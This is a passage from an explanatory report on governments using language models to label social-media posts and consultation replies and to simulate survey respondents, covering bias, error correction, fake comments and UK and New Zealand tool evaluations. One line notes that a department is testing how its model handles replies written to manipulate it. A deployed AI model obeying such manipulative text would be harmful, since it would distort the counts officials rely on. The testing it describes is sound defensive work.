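The largest distortion comes from small models. Kotte gave 280 tweets about abortion to Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Human labelers classified 67.5 percent of the tweets as against abortion. Mistral and Qwen each classified 43.9 percent that way, and Zephyr only 27.9 percent. The models labeled many of the opposing tweets they missed as having no stance. A government that relied on Zephyr would have thought opponents were a minority.

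Kotte calls this neutrality bias, a tendency to soften strong positions. Developers train chat models to avoid giving offence, which might make the models less likely to assign a strong label. But most of these tweets opposed abortion, so researchers can't tell from them whether the models softened strong views in general or undercounted opposition to abortion in particular. To find out, they would need to run similar tests on topics where most posts come from the other side.

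*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that models' stance labels were more biased for some contentious targets, including abortion, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The emotional tone of a text also skewed the labels. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) argues that a fixed political lean is particularly harmful when one model replaces a group of human coders. People with different politics can read the same text differently, and a single model removes that variety.

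Human coders are not neutral either. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an Austrian experiment in which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer randomly attached party names to political statements. Coders were more likely to rate a statement positively if it carried the Greens' name, and negatively if it carried the far-right Freedom Party's. The names of the two centrist parties had no effect.

The 2024 paper turns this into a test for models, in which each model labels 200 statements five times, once with each of four party names and once with none. If swapping "Greens" for "Freedom Party" changes the label, the model is responding to the party as well as to the argument. A government could run the same test before it starts counting. It costs almost nothing, and nobody has to decide which label is correct.

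### How the model and prompt can change a conclusion

The wording of the prompt also changed Kotte's results. When the prompt stressed safety and fairness, the share of tweets Mistral labeled as against abortion fell from 43.9 to 37.1 percent. When the prompt let the model reason briefly before answering, the share rose to 53.9 percent. The two prompts gave results about 17 points apart on the same tweets. Neither change consistently improved accuracy, and reasoning made Qwen's labeling slightly less accurate.

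Officials often care less about a single percentage than about a comparison, such as whether opposition rose after the budget or is higher in the north. Baumann and colleagues measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong answers to such questions, a problem they call "LLM hacking". They set up 2,361 comparisons, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They made each comparison first with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using several prompts for each task.

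Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion than human labels did about 31 percent of the time. Labels from the smallest models did so about half the time, and random labels would have done so 53 percent of the time. GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, missed 32 percent of the real differences, got the direction of another 4 percent wrong, and found a difference in 26 percent of the cases where there was none. Even when it correctly detected a difference, its estimate was within 10 percent of the true size only 2.7 percent of the time.

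A high F1 score reduces the risk of wrong conclusions but doesn't remove it. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still produced wrong conclusions 16 percent of the time. F1 doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one group, which can distort comparisons between groups. If opposition to a policy is higher in the north than in the south, a model that misses 10 percent of opponents in both regions will still show the north as more opposed. If it misses 20 percent in the north and none in the south, perhaps because of dialect, the difference may vanish.

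These models date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the gains were already shrinking. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to the 70-billion-parameter version reduced the risk only from 37 to 32 percent.

Choosing a good model doesn't prevent deliberate abuse. An analyst who tried different setups using only the seven strongest models could still produce a false difference in about 70 percent of the cases where none existed. Baumann and colleagues recommend that analysts commit to their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

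### Correcting the count

Analysts can remove much of the error from a total if they know how often the model makes each kind of mistake. Suppose 30 percent of posts oppose the heating cap, and the model detects 85 percent of those posts and correctly labels 90 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 posts, it counts 255 of the 300 that oppose the cap and mistakenly adds 70 of the other 700, so the dashboard shows 32.5 percent opposed.

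To recover the true figure, consider the two extremes. If nobody opposed the cap, the dashboard would still read 10 percent because of the mistakes. If everybody opposed it, the dashboard would read 85 percent. The true share therefore moves the reading across a range of 75 points. A reading of 32.5 is 22.5 points above the bottom of the range, and 22.5 ÷ 75 is 30 percent. As a formula:

True share = (reading − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.325 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.30

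Now suppose opposition rises to 40 percent over the next month. Opponents also start mocking the cap with a joke that the model often misclassifies, so its detection rate falls to 70 percent.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| True share of opponents | 30% | 40% |
| Opponents that the model detects | 85% | 70% |
| Others that it counts by mistake | 10% | 10% |
| Reading on the dashboard | 32.5% | 34% |
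| Corrected with the first month's error rates | 30% | 32% |
| Corrected with the current month's error rates | 30% | 40% |

Opposition has grown by 10 points, but the dashboard shows a rise of only 1.5. Last month's correction barely helps because it assumes the model still detects 85 percent of opponents. The correction has to use an up-to-date detection rate to show the full increase.

An estimate can also be right by accident. In Kotte's tests, Zephyr estimated that 43.0 percent of a set of tweets were hate speech, which was exactly the true share. It missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the others, but the two errors cancelled out. At those rates, a 10-point rise in hate speech would raise the estimate by only about 4.5 points. Officials who checked only the total would have trusted this model. Anyone who used its labels to act against individual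 authors would have accused many innocent people.

To find the error rates, people need to label a random sample of posts. Suppose they label 400 posts from the first month and find that 120 are from opponents and 280 are not. The model correctly labeled 102 of the 120 as opponents, or 85 percent, and wrongly labeled 28 of the 280 as opponents, or 10 percent. Analysts can also correct the model's total without using these rates. The model counted 130 opponents in the sample, or 32.5 percent, while people counted 120, or 30 percent, so analysts can subtract 2.5 percentage points from the model's figure for all the posts.

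The corrected figure would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way, compared with 4.5 points using the 400 human labels alone. With this simple correction, a million machine labels and 400 human ones are about as precise as 730 human labels. Hilbig recommends 100 to 300 hand-labelled texts for choosing a model. With 100, the corrected figure's margin here would be almost 7 points, which is too wide for following monthly changes.

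The sample has to be random, or the analysts at least have to know each post's chance of being included. Posts on which models disagree are useful for clarifying the instructions, but a sample of them would make the model look far less accurate than it is. The analysts also need a new sample each month because the error rates can change. Three people could label 400 posts for about $140 at the speed and pay of the crowd workers Wang and colleagues hired.

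Baumann and colleagues tested more sophisticated corrections that work on the same principle. These brought false findings down to the intended level, but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Some of the apparent precision of a large machine-labelled dataset is false, so a proper correction widens the margins of error. With 100 human labels and no model, the researchers found a false difference about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they combined human and machine labels without correcting them.

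A correction can only bring the count closer to what the human coders would have reported. If they misread a local joke, the corrected figure will contain the same mistake. If two coders disagree about a quarter of the posts, each will produce a different "true" share, and a ministry could publish both.

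## Does the resulting count match what the public thinks?

Suppose the analysts have labelled every post about the heating cap correctly. They know what share of posts support the cap, but the minister wants to know what share of adults do. Most adults haven't posted about the cap, a few have posted twenty times, and some accounts may not belong to real people.

### Who posts, and how often

Emil Hurja's mock ballots in 1935 missed most people without telephones. Counts of social media posts miss people who don't use the platform or who read it without posting. In 2021 Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 23 percent of American adults used Twitter (now X), and that the most active quarter of those users wrote 97 percent of the group's tweets. About 6 percent of adults therefore wrote almost all the tweets from this group that a government could have counted.

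Frequent posters also distort the count among people who do post. Say 1,000 people post about the heating cap and 600 of them support it, but each supporter posts once and each opponent posts three times. The analysts find 600 posts for the cap and 1,200 against, so the dashboard shows 33 percent support instead of 60. Counting each account once would fix this, but the analysts would have to keep account names next to the labels until they finished counting.

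The count depends on which platform a government measures, because people choose platforms partly for political reasons. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, some left-leaning users moved to Bluesky. If supporters of a policy were more likely to leave than opponents, support on X would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind.

Governments can also count only the posts they can access. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, and outsiders can't read closed Facebook groups. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and opened its replacement mainly to academic and non-profit researchers. On X, Wang and colleagues had a quota of 15,000 posts a month. If a topic drew a million posts a month and analysts collected them as they appeared, that quota would run out in about 11 hours, and the monthly figure would depend on who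 posted in those hours.

### Why five million posters can be worth 280 people

It seems natural to expect a count of millions of people to be close to the truth, even if they aren't quite typical. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng explained in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018) why this is wrong. Meng showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three numbers:

Error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

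Here f is the share of the population that the sample includes. The standard deviation σ measures how much people's views differ. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split and smaller otherwise. ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and holding the view. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to post, and positive if supporters are more likely to post.

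Take a country of 50 million adults who are evenly split over the heating cap. Five million of them post about it, so f is 0.1. If ρ is 0.02, then:

Error = 0.02 × √(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.02 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.03

The count shows 53 percent support when true support is 50 percent. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ ÷ √n. Here σ is 0.5, so a sample of about 280 would typically be off by the same 3 points. The minister would learn as much from 280 people chosen at random as from the 5 million who posted. Worse, an analyst who treated the posters as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.04 points.

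A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, and it comes from a small difference in behaviour. The table shows the effects other correlations would have in the same country.

| Correlation | Supporters who post | Opponents who post | Error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.15% | 9.85% | 0.75 points | 4,400 |
| 0.02 | 10.6% | 9.4% | 3 points | 280 |
| 0.05 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 7.5 points | 44 |
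| 0.1 | 13% | 7% | 15 points | 11 |

Polls work because random selection keeps the correlation extremely small. If a pollster drew names at random from these 50 million adults, the correlation would typically be about 0.00014, or about 1/140 of 0.02. A larger population also increases the error from counting posts, although it barely affects the error of a random sample. If the 5 million posters came from a population of 500 million and the correlation were still 0.02, the error would be about 10 points.

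Meng estimated from a large 2016 US election survey that the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The correlation for social media posts could well be larger, since people who post about a bill usually have strong feelings about it. Analysts can't calculate it from the posts, because that requires knowing what the whole population thinks.

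### A survey of 250,000 people that was off by 17 points

Vaccination offered a rare chance to check surveys against an official count, because health authorities recorded who had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official figures for American adults who had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

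The largest survey, which the Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University ran through Facebook, drew about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, and that of a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. An Axios–Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses a week stayed close to the official figures.

Meng's formula implies that the correlation in the Facebook survey was only about 0.01. But 250,000 people are about a thousandth of American adults, so the formula multiplies that correlation by about 32, and then by σ. Bradley and colleagues, who included Meng, calculated that a survey of this size can be as inaccurate as a random sample of 10 people.

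Both large surveys weighted their responses, giving more influence to groups that were underrepresented in the sample. The Census Bureau's weights also covered education and race. But weighting can't remove the bias if vaccinated people are more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, sex, race and education. Facebook also invited a random sample of its users, whereas posts about a heating cap come from whoever decides to write one. A government that weights posts by age and region should therefore expect at least as much bias, and probably more.

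### Comparisons with polls and election results

The best recent result for social media comes from the 2024 US presidential election. In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) used a language model to infer X users' characteristics and votes from their posts and images, then weighted the results to correct for groups underrepresented on X. The final poll, with 1,054 users, predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states plus Washington, DC) and put Trump's overall chance of winning at 65 percent.

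This result is better than a sceptic might think, since assuming that every state would vote as it did in 2020 would have got 45 right. But it covers only one election, and American votes follow party loyalty so closely that a model can often guess a vote from posts about other things. Guessing people's views on a new housing bill would be harder. A government that adopted the method would also be monitoring individuals.

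Simpler counts have a worse record. O'Connor and colleagues found in 2010 that the sentiment of tweets containing the word "jobs" correlated with US consumer confidence at up to about 0.8. The relationship did not hold when Conrad and colleagues extended the comparison to later years, and they suspected that the original match had been partly luck.

Another early success depended on which parties the researchers counted. Tumasjan and colleagues reported in 2010 that each party's share of mentions on Twitter was within 1.65 points, on average, of its share of the vote in the 2009 German election. Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen pointed out that the researchers had left out the Pirate Party, a new party focused on internet freedom. It had about 35 percent of the mentions, more than any other party, but won 2 percent of the vote.

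A count that was always 3 points too high would still be useful for following trends. The error doesn't stay the same, though, and can even change direction. Pew Research Center compared Twitter reactions to eight news events with polls in 2013. After a court ruled against California's ban on same-sex marriage, 46 percent of the Twitter reaction was positive and 8 percent was negative, while in a poll 33 percent of people were positive and 44 percent were negative. After Barack Obama's second inaugural address, however, Twitter was more negative than the public. (Pew was using older software, so some of these gaps may come from wrong labels.)

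This makes changes on a dashboard hard to interpret. If a heating cap fails in parliament and its angry supporters start posting more, measured support will rise even if real support hasn't changed. Analysts can check by running a proper poll from time to time, and would then use the social media count mostly to decide when a new poll is worth paying for.

### Comments from people who never wrote them

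Meng's formula assumes that everyone counted belongs to the population. In a consultation, an organised group can submit replies from people who don't exist. Suppose 10,000 real people reply to the heating consultation and 60 percent support the cap. If the group submits 5,000 fake replies against it, measured support falls to 40 percent.

In the best-documented case, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed in 2017 to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. After investigating for several years, the New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

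Fake comments supported both sides of the net neutrality debate. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments for repeal. The campaign's contractors were supposed to recruit people with offers such as gift cards, but they mostly fabricated consent and used real people's names and addresses. Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality under invented identities, and a 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of those with automated software. A language model that labeled every comment's stance correctly would still have counted all of them.

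Even with the fake comments removed, the rest would not have measured public opinion as a poll does. Ryan Singel, a Stanford researcher, isolated about 800,000 comments with unique wording and estimated that 99.7 percent of them opposed repeal. In a University of Maryland poll that December, 83 percent of respondents opposed it. The pollsters had first shown people arguments for both sides, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the public was clearly less united than the people who wrote in.

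Much of the fraud in 2017 was easy to spot because the comments repeated the same sentences. A fraudster with a language model can word every fake comment differently. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, demonstrated this in 2019 by submitting 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal consultation about Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew them. When he asked people to tell machine-written comments from human ones, they did no better than chance, even though the model he used was far weaker than today's.

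In a more recent case, southern California's regional air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments in 2025 opposing its plans to phase out gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had organised them through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written the comments. The sample is too small to estimate how many comments were fake, but it does show that staff can learn more by contacting senders than by studying the text.

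Polls that pay anyone who signs up have a related problem, because bots can answer them. Pew Research Center estimated in May 2026 that somebody with five AI bots, each completing 200 such surveys a day at $1 a survey, could earn $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, which recruits people at random and limits each to one account, the same person could earn about $22. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods and found that checking respondents against voter records made the results less accurate because it removed genuine people. A ministry that checks its dashboard against an opt-in online poll may therefore be comparing two contaminated figures.

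### Why a template letter is different

If a campaign group drafts a letter about heating bills and a pensioner reads it, agrees and sends it, the letter is evidence of one real person's opinion, even though she didn't write it. Template letters can look just like fake comments because thousands of people may send the same words. In the FCC case, the investigators objected to comments submitted in the names of people who had never agreed to send them.

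Officials can't tell genuine submissions from fraudulent ones by their wording, so a minister's claim that many come from "bots", as in a recent New Zealand dispute, is hard to settle by reading them. Deleting duplicates removes genuine comments along with fraudulent ones, and it misses fraud in which every comment is different. Machine-written text isn't necessarily fake either, because a pensioner might have asked a chatbot to put her own complaint into formal English.

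Officials listing the arguments people make need to read only one copy of a template letter, even if 10,000 people send it, because every copy makes the same few arguments. When officials count how many respondents take each side, they should include all 10,000 senders. But that count doesn't show what share of the country agrees with the letter, because the campaign group asked only its own supporters to write.

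### How many people is a simulated respondent worth?

A government could try to avoid these problems by having a language model predict how the whole population would answer. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such predictions as an equivalent number of survey respondents. A model is worth 50 respondents if its predictions are, on average, as accurate as the answers of 50 people chosen at random. They tested sixteen models from six developers.

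On 961 questions from established surveys, the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. Some of those survey results may have been in their training data. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey, but only 13 to 79 on each of the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues therefore also used 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after developers had trained all the models. The range was higher on these questions, at 7 to 49 respondents, probably because most of the polls came from the United States and western Europe, where models do best.

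The table converts some of these figures into typical errors for a question on which the public is evenly split.

| Source | Worth in random respondents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, established surveys | 23 | 10 points |
| Best model, new polls | 49 | 7 points |
| The same poll question, usually about 12 days earlier | 286 | 3 points |
| A random sample of 1,000 people | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

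By this measure, the best model on new polls does about as well as the 5 million posters would if the correlation between posting and supporting the cap were 0.05.

Combining models barely helps because they make the same mistakes. On the established surveys, all sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. An official who gets similar answers from three chatbots has therefore learned little about whether those answers are right.

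Models are more useful when combined with real answers. With the right weighting, combining 50 respondents with a model as accurate as 31 respondents gives an estimate as accurate as 81 respondents would. In a national poll of 1,000, adding a model equivalent to even 49 respondents would reduce the typical error only from 1.58 to 1.54 points. The gain is much larger for small groups within a poll. When Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the overall result of a question and asked it to predict how particular groups had answered, its predictions became as accurate as polling 163 people per group, up from 27. A government could use this method to improve its estimates of group opinion from a poll it has already paid for.

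Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, also report encouraging results. They asked four models to estimate people's guesses, in 125 countries, about what share of their fellow citizens would give up part of their income to fight climate change. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about 5 points. But it had been given each country's actual survey results on willingness to pay, and an ordinary statistical regression with the same kind of information did about as well. Given only the country's name, the model was off by 7.6 points.

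*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a study that used interviews with more than 1,000 people to create "digital twins", or simulated copies, of them. The study reported 85 percent accuracy on the General Social Survey, meaning that the twins matched people's answers 85 percent as often as those people repeated their own answers when asked again. If people repeated their answers 80 percent of the time, the twins would have matched them 68 percent of the time.

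### Where simulated answers go wrong

Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors in the views of Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

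The second problem is that the usual way of running the simulation can make a group look more united than it is. If 60 percent of moderate women support a policy, the most likely answer from any one of them is "support". A model that plays a moderate woman twenty times may give that answer every time, making the simulated group unanimous. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* includes an extreme example in which every simulated respondent gave an answer that only 43 percent of real people had chosen. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result.) Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had already found that ChatGPT's averages matched a major American survey well but that its answers varied too little.

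Asking the model directly for percentages helps. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared this with collecting individual simulated answers, using GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups. Asking what share of a group would choose each answer gave the more accurate distribution in 77 percent of cases, and it took one request instead of twenty. Bang and colleagues likewise found that simulating a panel of sixteen individuals didn't consistently beat asking for the percentages.

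Even then, an average hides large differences between questions. In tests by Bang and colleagues, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and an official can't tell in advance whether a particular question belongs to that tenth. The best model was also worth only 13 to 17 respondents on surveys of populations less visible online, such as those in Africa and Latin America. Powdthavee and Geiger found larger errors in poorer countries and those with fewer internet users. Simulation therefore has its own selection bias, because training text contains little from people who rarely post online.

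Training a model on survey answers can partly correct for this. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) predicted how Germans had voted in 2017. Without extra training, GPT-4o overestimated the vote for parties at the political extremes and rarely predicted that someone had not voted. They then trained small models on answers from either only students or only people from the state of Thuringia. These models generally estimated the national vote better than GPT-4o did, despite their badly skewed training samples. The approach failed with an even smaller sample of unemployed people.

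### Why they may miss a sudden change

A model learns about public opinion from text written before its training ended. If a scandal or a war changes people's minds the next week, the model will by default describe the old opinion. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) treats this as an advantage for historians. Wu used models released before the mass layoffs of US federal staff in 2025 to reconstruct how liberal or conservative each agency had seemed beforehand. The models' rankings agreed closely with a 2014 survey of officials. A minister who wants to know what people think after the layoffs needs more recent information.

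The evidence so far suggests that connecting a model to the internet doesn't reliably solve this. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) studied models that researchers had queried almost daily during the 2024 US election. Kamala Harris became the Democratic candidate that summer, after the models were trained. The typical model predicted that about 60 percent of voters would view Harris favourably, 10 to 15 points more than in polls, and two versions of GPT-4 predicted more than 80 percent. Models with internet access weren't consistently better. These are old models, and the researchers asked them to forecast exit polls, which isn't quite the same as asking what people thought that day.

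Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a similar pattern. Its simulated respondents came close to real ones on approval of Donald Trump, which pollsters measure constantly, but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer questions, and giving them live news didn't help.

Bang and colleagues found that current models gain little from other recent polls. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents on its own and 31 when given that week's results from other pollsters. With half of the results from the same survey, it was worth 54. When shown an earlier result for the same question, it moved that figure by less than a point on average. This was usually sensible because opinion rarely changes much in two weeks, but it suggests that the model would mostly repeat the last poll when opinion did change. None of these studies tested a model on a large, sudden shift in opinion,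 and models that search the web well might do better.

### Do governments use simulated respondents?

At least one government uses language models to simulate citizens, though not to measure opinion. Singapore's government technology agency has built an app called Echo, in which simulated citizens react to an official's draft announcement. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* explains that the agency based the characters on transcripts of real focus groups. In a test with an announcement about wage subsidies, a simulated small-business owner complained about costs, while a "critical intellectual" asked what would happen when the subsidies ended after three years. The agency warns that the characters "do not represent public opinion" and wants officials to use them to prepare for focus groups with real people.

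Claims of wider use are harder to verify. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes governments as increasingly using AI to predict how communities will react to policies, but doesn't name any of them. There seems to be no public record of a government presenting simulated answers as a measure of public opinion, although a ministry that did this for internal briefings would have little reason to announce it.

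## How do elected governments analyse what citizens send them?

Some of the best public records of governments using language models come from consultations. Britain has published detailed tests of two tools that sort citizens' replies. New Zealand has released the instructions for a model that counted 22,821 submissions on a disputed bill, so anyone can examine how it classified them as for or against.

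### Consult and the welfare reforms

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. The government has a tool called Consult that sorts responses into themes, and in 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions had to decide whether to use it for a consultation on disability benefits.

To help the department decide, the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, had 125 people review Consult's labels on 87,738 responses. In the first round, two people independently checked 1,000 responses to each of 17 questions. In the second, one person checked each of 70,738 responses. The F1 score, which measures how closely two sets of labels match, was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer and 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 percent of responses, while two reviewers chose identical themes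 for 65 percent.

The corrections barely changed which themes ranked highest, so a minister who read only the top five would have learned much the same from either version. On average, the corrections moved a theme by half a place in the ranking for its question, and only 4 of 140 themes moved by more than two places.

The Incubator concluded that Consult's labels are at least as good as those from a human process. But the reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks they disagreed with, rather than labelling responses from scratch.

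Suppose Consult ticks "cold homes" and "cost to taxpayers" on a reply about heating prices. One reviewer adds "shortages", and another unticks "cost to taxpayers". Consult's F1 score is 0.8 against the first reviewer and 0.67 against the second, but the two reviewers score only 0.5 against each other. Both started from Consult's answer and made different changes, so each agreed more with Consult than with the other reviewer. This could happen even if Consult's ticks were mediocre, as long as reviewers changed few of them.

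The other pair of figures has the same problem. If two reviewers each independently left 73 percent of responses unchanged, there would be about 53 percent that both left unchanged. They would agree on the rest only where they happened to make the same change.

The two scores also come from different rounds, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes in between. Results for a separate batch of replies, collected by a campaign website, suggest that this could affect scores a lot. In the first round, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against its two reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other. In the second round, with one reviewer per response, it scored about 0.86. The Incubator calls this a marked improvement but doesn't explain it.

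Reviewers made corrections, adding 19,047 themes and removing 6,498, and spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. The test can't show how many of the remaining themes they would have chosen themselves.

Consult also sorted evidence for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. The government said the tool processed more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking them. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 when compared with reviewers, who added themes to about 12 percent of responses. It scored 0.76 on an earlier Scottish consultation. The government plans to roll Consult out more widely in 2027, which leaves time to test it against reviewers who can't see its answers.

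### A blind test of the transport department's tool

Britain's Department for Transport ran such a test on a similar tool, which it built with the Alan Turing Institute, a research organisation. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool scored 0.75 in a blind test, in which people labelled the responses without seeing the tool's labels. It scored 0.93 in live consultations, where researchers saw its labels and amended them.

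| | Blind test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Did people see the tool's labels first? | No | Yes |
| Responses | 9,098, to 11 questions | 720, to 7 questions |
| Who wrote the responses | Mostly paid online participants | People replying about driving tests, and residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine |
| Who wrote the themes | People | The tool, with edits by officials |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
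| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Part of the gap probably comes from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Precision, the share of the tool's labels that people accepted, rose by 25 points, while recall rose by only 3, as one would expect if people often accept doubtful labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A more charitable explanation is that people who label from scratch overlook some themes and the tool reminds them.

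People influence each other in a similar way. Two of the department's researchers separately labelled 50 responses to one question, and their agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.77. For two other questions, each researcher instead checked a tenth of the other's finished labels, and agreement was 0.99. The questions differed, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Other differences between the blind and live tests could account for some of the gap. Crowd workers had labelled 93 percent of the blind responses. On the three questions that the department's own researchers labelled, the tool averaged 0.82, so the choice of text and labellers may explain about 7 of the 18 points. The tool may also be better at applying themes that it drafted itself. The department upgraded its models before the driving-test consultation, which supplied six of the seven live questions. The live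 score also gained one point from a scoring rule that gives full marks when the tool and the reviewer both find no themes.

Consult's score of 0.816 comes from the same kind of test as the 0.93, in which reviewers saw the labels. If seeing the labels explains the whole 18-point gap and had the same effect on Consult's reviewers, a blind test of Consult would give about 0.64. If it explains 11 points, the result would be about 0.71. These are rough guesses, since the tools and the consultations differ.

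A lower score wouldn't prove that Consult is worse than people, because two reviewers working blind would presumably agree less with each other too. On all eight questions that crowd workers labelled, the transport department's tool agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another. It did worse against the two trained researchers, scoring 0.60 for agreement with them on the question where they scored 0.77 with each other. That comparison covers only 50 responses, but it is relevant because a ministry would otherwise employ trained researchers.

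A cleaner experiment would give the same responses and themes to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and hide the tool's labels from one group. The Incubator already had 125 reviewers at work, so it could have done this at little extra cost.

### From labels to a report

The transport department has used its tool on about 200,000 responses. The consultation on driving tests drew about 25,600 replies to each of six questions. A call for evidence on ports drew about 34 replies per question, averaging 260 words each. The department estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation.

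Officials spend most of their checking time on the themes. They read a random sample of responses, then merge, reword, drop or add themes. Checking the labels afterwards is optional. The department reasons that people choose whether to reply to a consultation, so an exact percentage means little. Its guidance encourages officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt". In a 2024 consultation, Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, checked the themes a model had found but didn't count how many responses contained each one.

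This is a sensible way to treat the figures, but the transport tool also puts a confidence interval around each theme's share, which could make the share look more certain than it is. The interval shows how much the share might vary if a similar set of people had replied instead, but it doesn't account for labelling errors. With 25,600 replies, a theme with a 20 percent share would get an interval of about half a percentage point either way, however many of the labels were wrong.

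The department had hoped that the model could flag its own doubtful labels, but it rated every label the department tested as almost certain, including the wrong ones. Researchers who checked its work found that it sometimes "read too much between the lines" or misidentified whether a writer was for or against something. The department is also testing how the model handles replies written to manipulate it in ways that wouldn't work on a human reader.

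### New Zealand's count

In November 2024, David Seymour, New Zealand's Minister for Regulation, asked the public for its views on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill. The bill would set out principles of good lawmaking, including respect for property rights, and create a board to assess laws against them. Many opponents thought it would put property ahead of the environment and ignore the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs.

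Public Voice, a consultancy, used a language model to label every submission for the ministry. The Ministry for Regulation's *Summary of Submissions* (2025) gives these totals:

| Submitters | Opposed | Full or partial support | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 19,718 | 56 | 2,566 | 22,340 |
| Organisations | 301 | 20 | 46 | 367 |
| Iwi and hapū (Māori tribes and subtribes) | 89 | 0 | 25 | 114 |
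| All | 20,108 | 76 | 2,637 | 22,821 |

Ministry staff labelled a sample of submissions by hand, and the model was then adjusted until its labels "closely matched" theirs. The method appendix does not give the sample size or an accuracy figure. Any accuracy figure from that sample would have overstated how well the model labelled the other submissions, because the model had been adjusted to fit the sample. To measure its accuracy fairly, staff would have had to label a second sample after the adjustments ended.

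### The instructions behind the count

On 10 July, the Ministry for Regulation released two prompts in reply to a citizen's request (*Official information request*, 2025). The first prompt has four labels. To count as "support", a submission has to explicitly endorse or strongly praise the bill as a whole. "Oppose" has five general conditions, followed by 17 more, any one of which is enough. For example, a submission counts as opposed if it calls the principles unbalanced, or backs the submission of Jane Kelsey, a prominent critic of the bill.

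Five of the 17 conditions depend on the words "I do not support". That repetition suggests somebody added a line each time the model missed an opponent in the sample, although the ministry hasn't said so.

Some of the rules contradict each other. Suppose somebody writes, "The principles are sensible, but I don't want the board." This could receive any of three labels:

- **Oppose**, because it explicitly rejects a key component of the bill.
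- **Partial support**, because it sees good aspects of the bill but has reservations.
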